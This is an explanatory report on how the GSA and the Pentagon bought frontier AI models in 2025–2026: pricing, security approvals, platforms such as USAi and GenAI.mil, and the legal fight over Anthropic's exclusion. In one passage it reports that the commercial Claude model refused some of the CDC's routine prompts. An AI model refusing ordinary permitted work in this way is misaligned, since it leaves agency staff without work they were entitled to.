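# How the GSA and the Pentagon buy frontier AI: the 2025 contracts and what followed

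## Two buyers and the same four companies

In the summer of 2025 the US government made two sets of deals for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write code and draft documents. One buyer was the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. The other was the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government. Both made deals with the same four frontier AI companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok).

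The Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million a company, while GSA announced prices of a dollar or less. Neither figure is a good guide to what the government paid. Each Pentagon award was an agreement to build something new, and the government initially funded about 1% of it. GSA's prices were introductory offers on finished products, open to any eligible agency. By December 2026, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic, while civilian agencies were buying Claude under a new GSA agreement.

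### Who buys for whom

GSA is the government's central purchasing office. In the release announcing its Anthropic deal, GSA (2025) said it oversees more than $110 billion in goods and services through federal contracts. Most of that is other agencies' spending. GSA agrees on price and terms with a supplier, and each agency then decides whether to order. GSA cannot make the Treasury or the State Department use Claude, and it has even less power over Congress and the courts, to which it offered Claude "pending their approval".

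GSA was closer to a broker, while the Pentagon's buyer, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), spends the Pentagon's own money on the Pentagon's own projects. CDAO's agreements don't bind civilian agencies. It also supplies other offices within the department. When it announced the July 2025 awards, CDAO said it was already giving the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations), the Secretary's office and the Joint Staff access to commercial models through an Army platform.

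### The Pentagon awards

OpenAI received the first award, in June 2025. The Department of War's notice describes it as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) contains almost identical notices for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is xAI's legal name, as xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* confirms. All four companies were to develop prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the Pentagon's office work.

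An other transaction agreement is a contract outside the government's standard purchasing rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Pentagon uses these agreements to develop prototypes, with contracting officials tailoring the terms themselves. Jack Poulson, who writes about technology companies' government work, notes that the agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. Much of the public information about the money therefore comes from the award notices and from HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, which lists all four agreements as competed through an open solicitation.

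The prototypes were to be "agentic", meaning that they would act on what they produced, whereas a generative model only produces text or images. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of a holiday, for which a generative model plans the itinerary and an agentic system books the hotel with the traveller's credit card. CDAO wanted agentic "workflows", chains of tasks that software carries out with little prompting, but did not specify their uses beyond "a variety of mission areas".

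A year later, Sam Biddle (2026) reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Intercept had obtained the papers, many of them heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records. They cover logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and warfighting. All four agreements include an "information sharing" provision under which the companies and the military exchange data.

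The work was also slow and exploratory, at least for one supplier. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the government in March, describes the CDAO agreement as a plan to scope and develop use cases and "eventually" to design a prototype service. Anthropic had spent the months since July on the scoping. The company had no obvious reason to understate its progress in the lawsuit, though it did have reasons to present itself as diligent.

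### Why $200 million was not a payment

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, but the government doesn't have to spend that much. It has committed only the money it has obligated, or formally set aside for the contract. Each of the four notices lists an obligation of $1,999,998 from fiscal year 2025 research funds. The four obligations total just under $8 million, about one per cent of the $800 million combined ceiling.

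CDAO had to take up further options to get from $2 million towards $200 million, and Breaking Defense noted on the day of the July awards that this "isn't guaranteed". Anthropic announced an agreement "with a $200 million ceiling", and Kelly (2025), writing for Google's public-sector business, called its award a "$200 million-ceiling contract". Even the full $200 million would have been modest for the suppliers, since OpenAI alone was then reporting $10 billion in annualized revenue.

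OpenAI's spending record extends to the latest date. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, last updated on March 31, 2026, lists about $2.0 million in total obligations. The award's potential value rose from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999 in the nine months after signing. That value leaves out the $200 million ceiling, which shows how loosely the ceiling is tied to recorded spending. The claim that OpenAI "received" $200 million from the 2025 award overstates the documented sum about a hundredfold, though the record does not rule out later payments or payments under separate agreements for classified work.

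Sources differ on how long the agreements run. The award notices give July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four. HigherGov's record for OpenAI shows an original end date of June 15, 2026, which the Pentagon later moved to June 15, 2027. HigherGov lists the other three with two-year terms from the outset, ending on July 14, 2027 (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* for Google and *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015* for xAI). Anthropic's announcement also gave a two-year term. Two years is the better-supported figure for the agreements as a whole, and July 2026 was perhaps the target for the first funded piece of work.

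### What became of the four agreements

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to expand the prototype deals so that the models would run across its classified networks. Each company's agreement then developed differently.

OpenAI and the government signed a document on February 6, 2026 accepting an expanded version of their agreement. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, to help staff use the system. Which text is in force is disputed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a version that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was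 the signed contract, but hours later, after the reporters had approached OpenAI, asked them to disregard the confirmation. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. Given the lawyer's reversal, outsiders should be cautious about treating any single clause as binding.

Google and xAI also moved on to classified work. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The eight included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then had absorbed xAI, but not Anthropic. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms and asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording in May matched its wording in February, and how the May agreements differed from a deal that xAI had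 struck in February for classified use. Without the texts, it is unclear whether the May agreements replaced the 2025 prototype deals or added to them. For unclassified work, Gemini was already available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT in August.

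Anthropic's agreement ended. Fortune (2026) reported on February 28 that the company's "$200 million contract" had been cancelled after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The money at stake was much smaller than that, since the only obligation on public record for the agreement is the original $1,999,998. Anthropic had more to lose from the removal of Claude from classified systems. According to its complaint, Claude had entered those systems through partnerships with other defence contractors that began in 2024, a year before CDAO signed anything with the company directly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of this work had moved to other suppliers. Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had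 been "solely reliant on one model". The four equal awards of June and July 2025 look like a hedge against such reliance, but prototypes still at the scoping stage could not replace a system already in use.

### From a catalogue listing to an agency's order

GSA's route starts with the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing list of approved suppliers, products and prices from which agencies can order without negotiating from scratch. State and local governments can use it too. GSA calls it the government's primary procurement vehicle and counted more than $52.5 billion in sales through it in fiscal year 2025. GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in early August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Grok was not in that batch, though xAI's customer agreement, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, refers to orders under a GSA Schedule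 contract.

A listing only makes a product available at a catalogue price. The discount comes from OneGov, a programme that GSA launched in April 2025 to bargain with technology companies as if the whole government were one customer. According to MeriTalk, OneGov's first deal with Google gave agencies 71% off the Schedule price of Google Workspace, the company's office software, until the end of September 2025, whatever the size of the order. Under OneGov, an office buying fifty licences, which would normally have little leverage, pays the same price as the largest department.

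An agency makes a purchase only when it places an order. For Gemini, Carahsoft's *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, a one-page guide for buyers, lists an item code, a price of $0.47 per agency for one year and a closing date of September 30, 2026. An agency that doesn't order that item owes nothing under GSA's agreement with Google. GSA described the offer as "valid through 2026", and the reseller's closing date suggests that this meant the fiscal year, which ends in September.

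GSA announced the first AI offer, from OpenAI, in August 2025. Each participating agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1 for a year. OpenAI added training and unlimited use of its advanced models for a further 60 days. On August 12, Anthropic followed with Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, also for $1 and for up to a year. CDO Magazine's *After OpenAI, GSA Strikes $1 Government-Wide AI Deal with Anthropic* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's offer to the executive branch with Anthropic's to all three branches. Executive agencies were to order Claude through the Schedule, and Congress and the courts through their own contracts on the same terms.

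Google undercut both on August 21 with an offer of $0.47 an agency. It Included the Gemini models, enterprise search, image and video generation, the research assistant NotebookLM, several ready-made agents and tools for staff to build more (GSA, 2025). xAI followed in September at $0.42 for 18 months, until March 2027, which GSA advertised as its lowest price and longest term so far. The deal covered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with xAI engineers to help agencies set them up. The difference between a dollar and 42 cents is negligible in a federal budget, and all of these prices are nominal for a year or more of access to a frontier model.

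Sources differ on whether Anthropic's $1 price was per agency or per user. In September 2026, when the offer was about to run out, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) both gave the price as $1 per user. At that rate, a department with 100,000 staff would pay $100,000 instead of $1. The original price was per agency, since GSA's own release of August 2025 lists "Access for $1 Per Agency" as the first key feature. The later reports may reflect a change in the listing or a mistake. Ordinary discounts have since replaced the original offers. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI now charges by use, and *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) sets a 40% discount.

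Ask Sage, a company that helps organizations use AI products from several makers, filed protests against the $1 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within days. Wakeman (2025), in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, lists its objections, including that the agreements sidestepped competition, broke the pricing rules for commercial products and fell short of federal security requirements. Ask Sage also predicted that agencies would become locked in to the suppliers. The company had an obvious interest, since it is hard to compete with a $1 price. The offers were still running a year later.

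### Where the routes meet

The Pentagon bought the same product, a set of prototypes, from all four companies, and it was the only buyer under those contracts. The GSA offers varied more.

| Company | Pentagon award and ceiling | OneGov date and original price | OneGov product | Buyers eligible for the OneGov price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025, $200 million | August 2025, $1 per agency for one year | ChatGPT Enterprise | Federal agencies in the executive branch |
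| Anthropic | July 14, 2025, $200 million | August 12, 2025, $1 per agency for up to one year | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts |
| Google | July 14, 2025, $200 million | August 21, 2025, $0.47 per agency for one year | Gemini for Government | Federal agencies |
| xAI | July 14, 2025, $200 million | September 2025, $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | Federal agencies |

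The Pentagon apparently could not have bought Anthropic's product at GSA's price instead of using its own agreement, because GSA described the executive-branch buyers as "federal civilian". The other three releases refer to federal agencies without that limit. Their wording would have allowed the Pentagon to buy ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok for office use at the OneGov price, provided that the product had the security approvals the Pentagon requires for its data. None of the releases mentions a Pentagon order. A chatbot subscription also would not have given CDAO the engineers it wanted to build tools for military work.

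xAI came nearest to joining the two routes. It launched a government business, Grok for Government, on the day of its Pentagon award, and the same name reappears in GSA's September release. That release also offers agencies an upgrade to paid Grok subscriptions that meet the Pentagon's Impact Levels, its scale for how sensitive the data on a cloud service may be. So a 42-cent trial could lead to a full-price sale, to military customers among others. When Fortune (2025) asked about the July launch, however, GSA gave no sign of a joint arrangement. It said that it welcomed "all American companies and models who abide by our terms and conditions".

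The other link is political. GSA tied each of its four deals to America's AI Action Plan, the White House programme that calls for wider use of AI in government. The Pentagon awards are more loosely connected to the plan, since the White House published it on July 23, 2025, after CDAO had announced all four. Both sets of deals belong to the same push for adoption, and Anthropic's complaint presents them that way, but no single contract or negotiation covered both. This separation mattered in February 2026, because cancelling the CDAO agreement did not in itself affect Anthropic's OneGov price. The dispute spread to the civilian agencies only when President Trump issued a further order to every federal department.

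## Platforms and security approvals

After a contract is signed, someone in government still has to decide that the service is secure enough for the data employees will type into it, and then give them access. Each civilian agency can do this itself or join USAi, GSA's shared platform. For unclassified work, the Pentagon does it once for the whole department, on GenAI.mil.

A civilian agency buying on its own usually orders the product through a reseller. Its security staff check the product's status with FedRAMP, the government-wide programme that approves cloud services. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk by signing an authority to operate, and the agency can hand out accounts. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said getting this authority takes months. Palmer argued that with USAi,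 GSA has already done the "boring" work of acquisition and testing, so an agency can "turn the key" and start.

At the Pentagon, an AI service needs clearance at the right Impact Level before it can go on GenAI.mil. Staff then log in and pick a model.

### USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free platform where agencies could try AI models before buying them. It grew out of GSAi, a chatbot GSA had rolled out to its own staff in March. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, the first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. xAI's Grok was not among them, although xAI had started its government business a month earlier. All federal agencies, including the Pentagon, were eligible to use USAi.

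Staff get a chat assistant and help with code and document summaries, and agency programmers can connect the models to their own software. Administrators have a console where, according to the trade magazine FedTech (2025), they can control who uses which model, track the cost, and compare models on performance, safety and suitability for a particular job. They can also write their own tests. After a trial, an agency can buy the model through the normal federal marketplace or keep using it in USAi.

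GSA puts each model through three evaluations before listing it, an official told FedScoop. One covers safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. Another measures how well it answers questions. The last is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail.

By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using USAi, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk's report on a speech by GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch. These figures count agencies rather than people, so a commission with a few dozen staff counts the same as a cabinet department. GSA began charging for the platform in September.

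Much of the early use was cautious. In Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the discounted OneGov deals as a way for interested agencies to experiment on "low-risk use cases". Many of these agencies had previously had only "early, light contact" with the technology.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025 for its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and offered them free training. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several models. Officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to follow.

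Gemini was the only model on the platform for almost nine months. Pentagon leaders had promised Grok for "early 2026", according to a Department of War news page published when the department announced in February that ChatGPT was coming too. Both became available on August 31. Claude was never added because Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree on how the military could use it.

Google's model reached GenAI.mil within five months of the company's CDAO award, while OpenAI's and xAI's took more than a year. These intervals are a rough measure of delay because the launch releases for Gemini and Grok don't mention the prototype agreements, and the Pentagon may have bought access to GenAI.mil's models separately.

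Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. Before the platform launched, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly on models built in-house, according to James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users after two months. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that on September 22, 2026, Mazol put the total at 1.7 million, of whom about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

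Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another senior official. The two figures can't both have been current, because a platform can't have had fewer users in total than in one week. Mazol's was probably out of date. The Department of War had already given 1.7 million three weeks earlier, in its release on Grok's arrival, and two new chatbots may well have drawn people in. The higher figure may also have counted people twice if they opened both Gemini and ChatGPT. The 1.7 million figure is safer to quote because it has the clearer definition, unique users since launch.

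Most of the work is administrative. Vincent reports that ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. The Pentagon suggested Grok for market research by purchasing staff and for managing supply chains. A shortage of computing power may limit wider use. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told the September conference. He urged the department to use models no larger than each task needs.

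### What each approval checks

FedRAMP approves cloud services at three levels, Low, Moderate and High, according to how much damage a breach could do. Assessors check, among other things, who can get into the system, how the supplier encrypts data and what happens after a break-in. The main advantage is that a second agency can reuse the evidence the first one accepted.

FedRAMP has a route called 20x that is faster than its slow traditional process because it relies more on automated evidence and less on long written documentation. GSA (2025) gave priority on this route to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. At the end of December 2025, it expected to complete the first three such authorizations in January. They were at the Low level, which limits how sensitive the data can be.

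Security approval doesn't have to come before the sale. According to *Buy SI*, GSA's page for agencies buying AI, suppliers must be FedRAMP-authorized "or in the process of obtaining authorization". (SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current label for AI.) An agency can therefore be offered a product at a OneGov price before FedRAMP has finished reviewing it.

FedRAMP leaves each agency to decide whether it should run the service. The agency makes that decision when it considers granting an authority to operate, based on which data it will put in, which of its systems the model will connect to and who will have accounts. Two agencies can therefore reach different decisions about the same product. GSA advises buyers to build on an authority that another agency has already granted, which saves money.

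The Pentagon's Impact Levels apply to the cloud environments and services that hold its data. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which the government doesn't release, such as personnel files, and Level 5 is the highest authorization for such data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Level 7, which is only a semi-official term, covers "highly restricted data", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

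A facility clearance applies to a company rather than its product, so a company can have a cleared workforce and an unapproved product, or the reverse. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets the Pentagon's contractors and decides whether each can be trusted with classified work, based on factors such as its ownership and senior managers.

### Whether anyone tests the model

All four check data, infrastructure or the company. None tests whether a model gives true answers, refuses the right requests or behaves sensibly when it acts on its own. A chatbot that invents case law could still pass FedRAMP High if its supplier protected the data well enough.

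The clearest test of a model's behaviour on either route is the one GSA runs before listing the model on USAi, and an agency can avoid it by ordering directly from a reseller. GSA recommends a pilot before a large purchase but does not require one. Even on USAi, the checks the official described are fairly basic for models that can write software or carry out tasks unsupervised.

Less is public about the Pentagon's testing. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil "after months of security testing". The phrase suggests work on the hosting environment, though the testing could have included attempts to manipulate the model. The release for Gemini's launch claimed that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning invented facts, but gave no test results. In 2026 the government conceded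 in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The term is fair, because a security approval leaves the model's inner workings unexamined.

### Claude's approvals, step by step

Claude's approvals are the best documented, because Anthropic's lawsuit put the sequence on record. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude in June 2025 for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5 are the highest levels on their respective scales for unclassified data. Claude had these approvals before Anthropic's deals with CDAO that July and GSA that August.

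Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It already restricted how military customers could use its technology, and the court noted that the Pentagon didn't then regard those restrictions as a security risk.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Claude was already approved at Level 5, the security standard for every tool on the platform, and had been since before Gemini went live there, so a lack of security approval was evidently not what kept Claude off.

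OpenAI and xAI won their Pentagon awards before their products went live at Level 5. OpenAI received its award in June 2025, and ChatGPT Mil went live at that level fourteen months later, after the security testing that Tucker reported. Similarly, xAI received its award in July 2025 and launched Grok at Level 5 the following August. GSA advertised a paid Grok upgrade that was in line with FedRAMP and the Impact Levels, which implies that the 42-cent version didn't yet meet them. None of this was necessarily irregular, because CDAO was paying for prototypes, and a company can begin designing one before its product is fit for live data.

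*Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google's current GSA deal includes cloud products authorized at FedRAMP High, but that wording leaves unclear whether every tool in Gemini for Government has the same status.

| Company and product | FedRAMP | Impact Level for unclassified data | Classified networks | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude | High, June 2025 | 4 and 5, June 2025; never on GenAI.mil | In use through partners before the 2026 ban; no May 2026 agreement | Approval |
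| Google: Gemini for Government | High for Google Cloud products in the GSA deal | 5, by December 2025 | May 2026 agreement, Levels 6 and 7 | Unclear |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise (GSA), ChatGPT Mil (Pentagon) | Authorized or in process, as GSA requires | 5 for ChatGPT Mil, by August 2026 | May 2026 agreement, Levels 6 and 7 | Pentagon contract, apparently |
| xAI: Grok for Government | Authorized or in process, as GSA requires | 5, by August 2026 | May 2026 agreement through SpaceX, Levels 6 and 7 | Both contracts, apparently |

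The Pentagon gives Grok's supplier as Starshield AI, a name that xAI's business has used since it became part of SpaceX.

### One name, different models

Two agencies that use Claude may be using different versions of it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, had the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The District Court didn't describe the prompts, but they may well have included questions about dangerous pathogens, which are routine at the CDC but alarming from an anonymous member of the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the outcome. A security approval would not have caught the problem, because the service was protecting the data properly.

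National-security users had Claude Gov, a separate set of models available to the Pentagon since March 2025. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov kept only a limited form of monitoring. Its safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

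The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon's platform partners to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

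The Claude product names are easy to confuse. The court described GSA's August 2025 deal as covering Claude Gov, but GSA's announcement listed Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. GSA's list is the better guide to what civilian agencies could order.

It is harder to tell how far the other companies' military versions differ from their public ones. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* refers to the department's "special version of Gemini", and ChatGPT Mil has its own name, but the Pentagon's announcements cover security and features, not what the models will refuse. The disputed OpenAI draft calling for "minimal refusal rates" suggests that refusals can matter a good deal to a military buyer.

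### The classified networks

GenAI.mil stops at Level 5, while the May 2026 agreements for classified networks cover Levels 6 and 7. Besides OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names Nvidia, which makes AI chips; Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs; and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which are best known in government for software and cloud computing. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement.

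The list included companies that sell proprietary models, open-source developers, and infrastructure providers. Emil Michael presented this mix as the way to avoid relying on a single supplier, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven, a military software system from the contractor Palantir.

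Breaking Defense described all eight companies' AI as approved for both levels. But a Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the department did not say when the models would be available or whether it was paying for them. In September Mazol was still speaking in the future tense about spreading frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter controls. Some replacements for Claude must have been running by then, since most of its classified work had already moved to other suppliers.

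## Terms of use and the exclusion of Anthropic

Claude met the security standard for GenAI.mil but never appeared there, because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides what the military may do with a model it has bought. Software companies normally limit how customers can use their products through a usage policy, and a customer who dislikes the policy can buy from another company. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used the model.

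### The "any lawful use" term

When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up all but its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and fire without a person deciding to.

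On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. That instruction came under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei's case was largely about Claude's reliability. He argued that it wasn't dependable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company also believed that dropping the two limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei accepted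 that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't add restrictions beyond those in the law. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in private, but objected to any company holding a veto over military operations. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. An exception procedure softens a ban, but it also gives the supplier a say in the middle of an operation, and a commander would understandably object to that.

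In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product that is critical to a mission.

The harder disagreement was over who should decide what is allowed where the law is permissive or out of date. "Any lawful use" leaves that to the government, whose own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether something is lawful. Anthropic's wording would have given a private company part of the decision, though in practice a small part, since Anthropic had no direct way to police its limits.

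The other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It is less clear what each got in return. OpenAI announced a deal on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and outsiders can't check his claim without the full texts of the companies' agreements.

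Even if a buyer has the right to use a model for anything lawful, the model may still refuse some requests, depending on how the company trained it. That may be why the disputed OpenAI draft dealt with refusals separately.

### How the dispute reached civilian agencies

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers national security, and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

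The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, in a post on Truth Social. Agencies "like the Department of War" would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and barred every company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As written, the ban on commercial activity would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this ban.

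The same day, GSA told agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately and announced that it was removing the company from the Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies thus lost access to Claude through the shared platform, as well as the ordinary way of ordering it directly.

Other agencies that had taken no part in the dispute followed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury removed it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. A partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the February 27 orders.

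The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contractors' agreements. The District Court dates that order March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later appeals court opinion, dates it March 6. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September, when some classified work still used Claude.

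But negotiations had not quite ended. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation as it was before February 27. This ended the legal basis for GSA's removal of Claude. The government appealed but didn't seek an emergency stay, and Lin wrote in August that it had been complying with the injunction for more than five months. By September, GSA and Anthropic were extending their OneGov deal.

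By then parts of the government were also interested in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were deploying it.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged both exclusions on March 9. It had to go to two courts because Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review exclusions under one of the laws. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two laws give separate powers. A win against one designation therefore left the other in effect.

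| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Defense Secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: upheld, 2 to 1 |

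Lin's case also covered the President's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit.

On the designation itself, Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In Lin's view, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the model is on a Pentagon system. It can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Many software suppliers could attempt that,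 though, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. Hegseth said that milder measures weren't available, but the record contained no discussion of any. Under the department's rules, the intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

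Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum gave some support for this, listing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting, and that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, had acted unlawfully in ending their use of Claude. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

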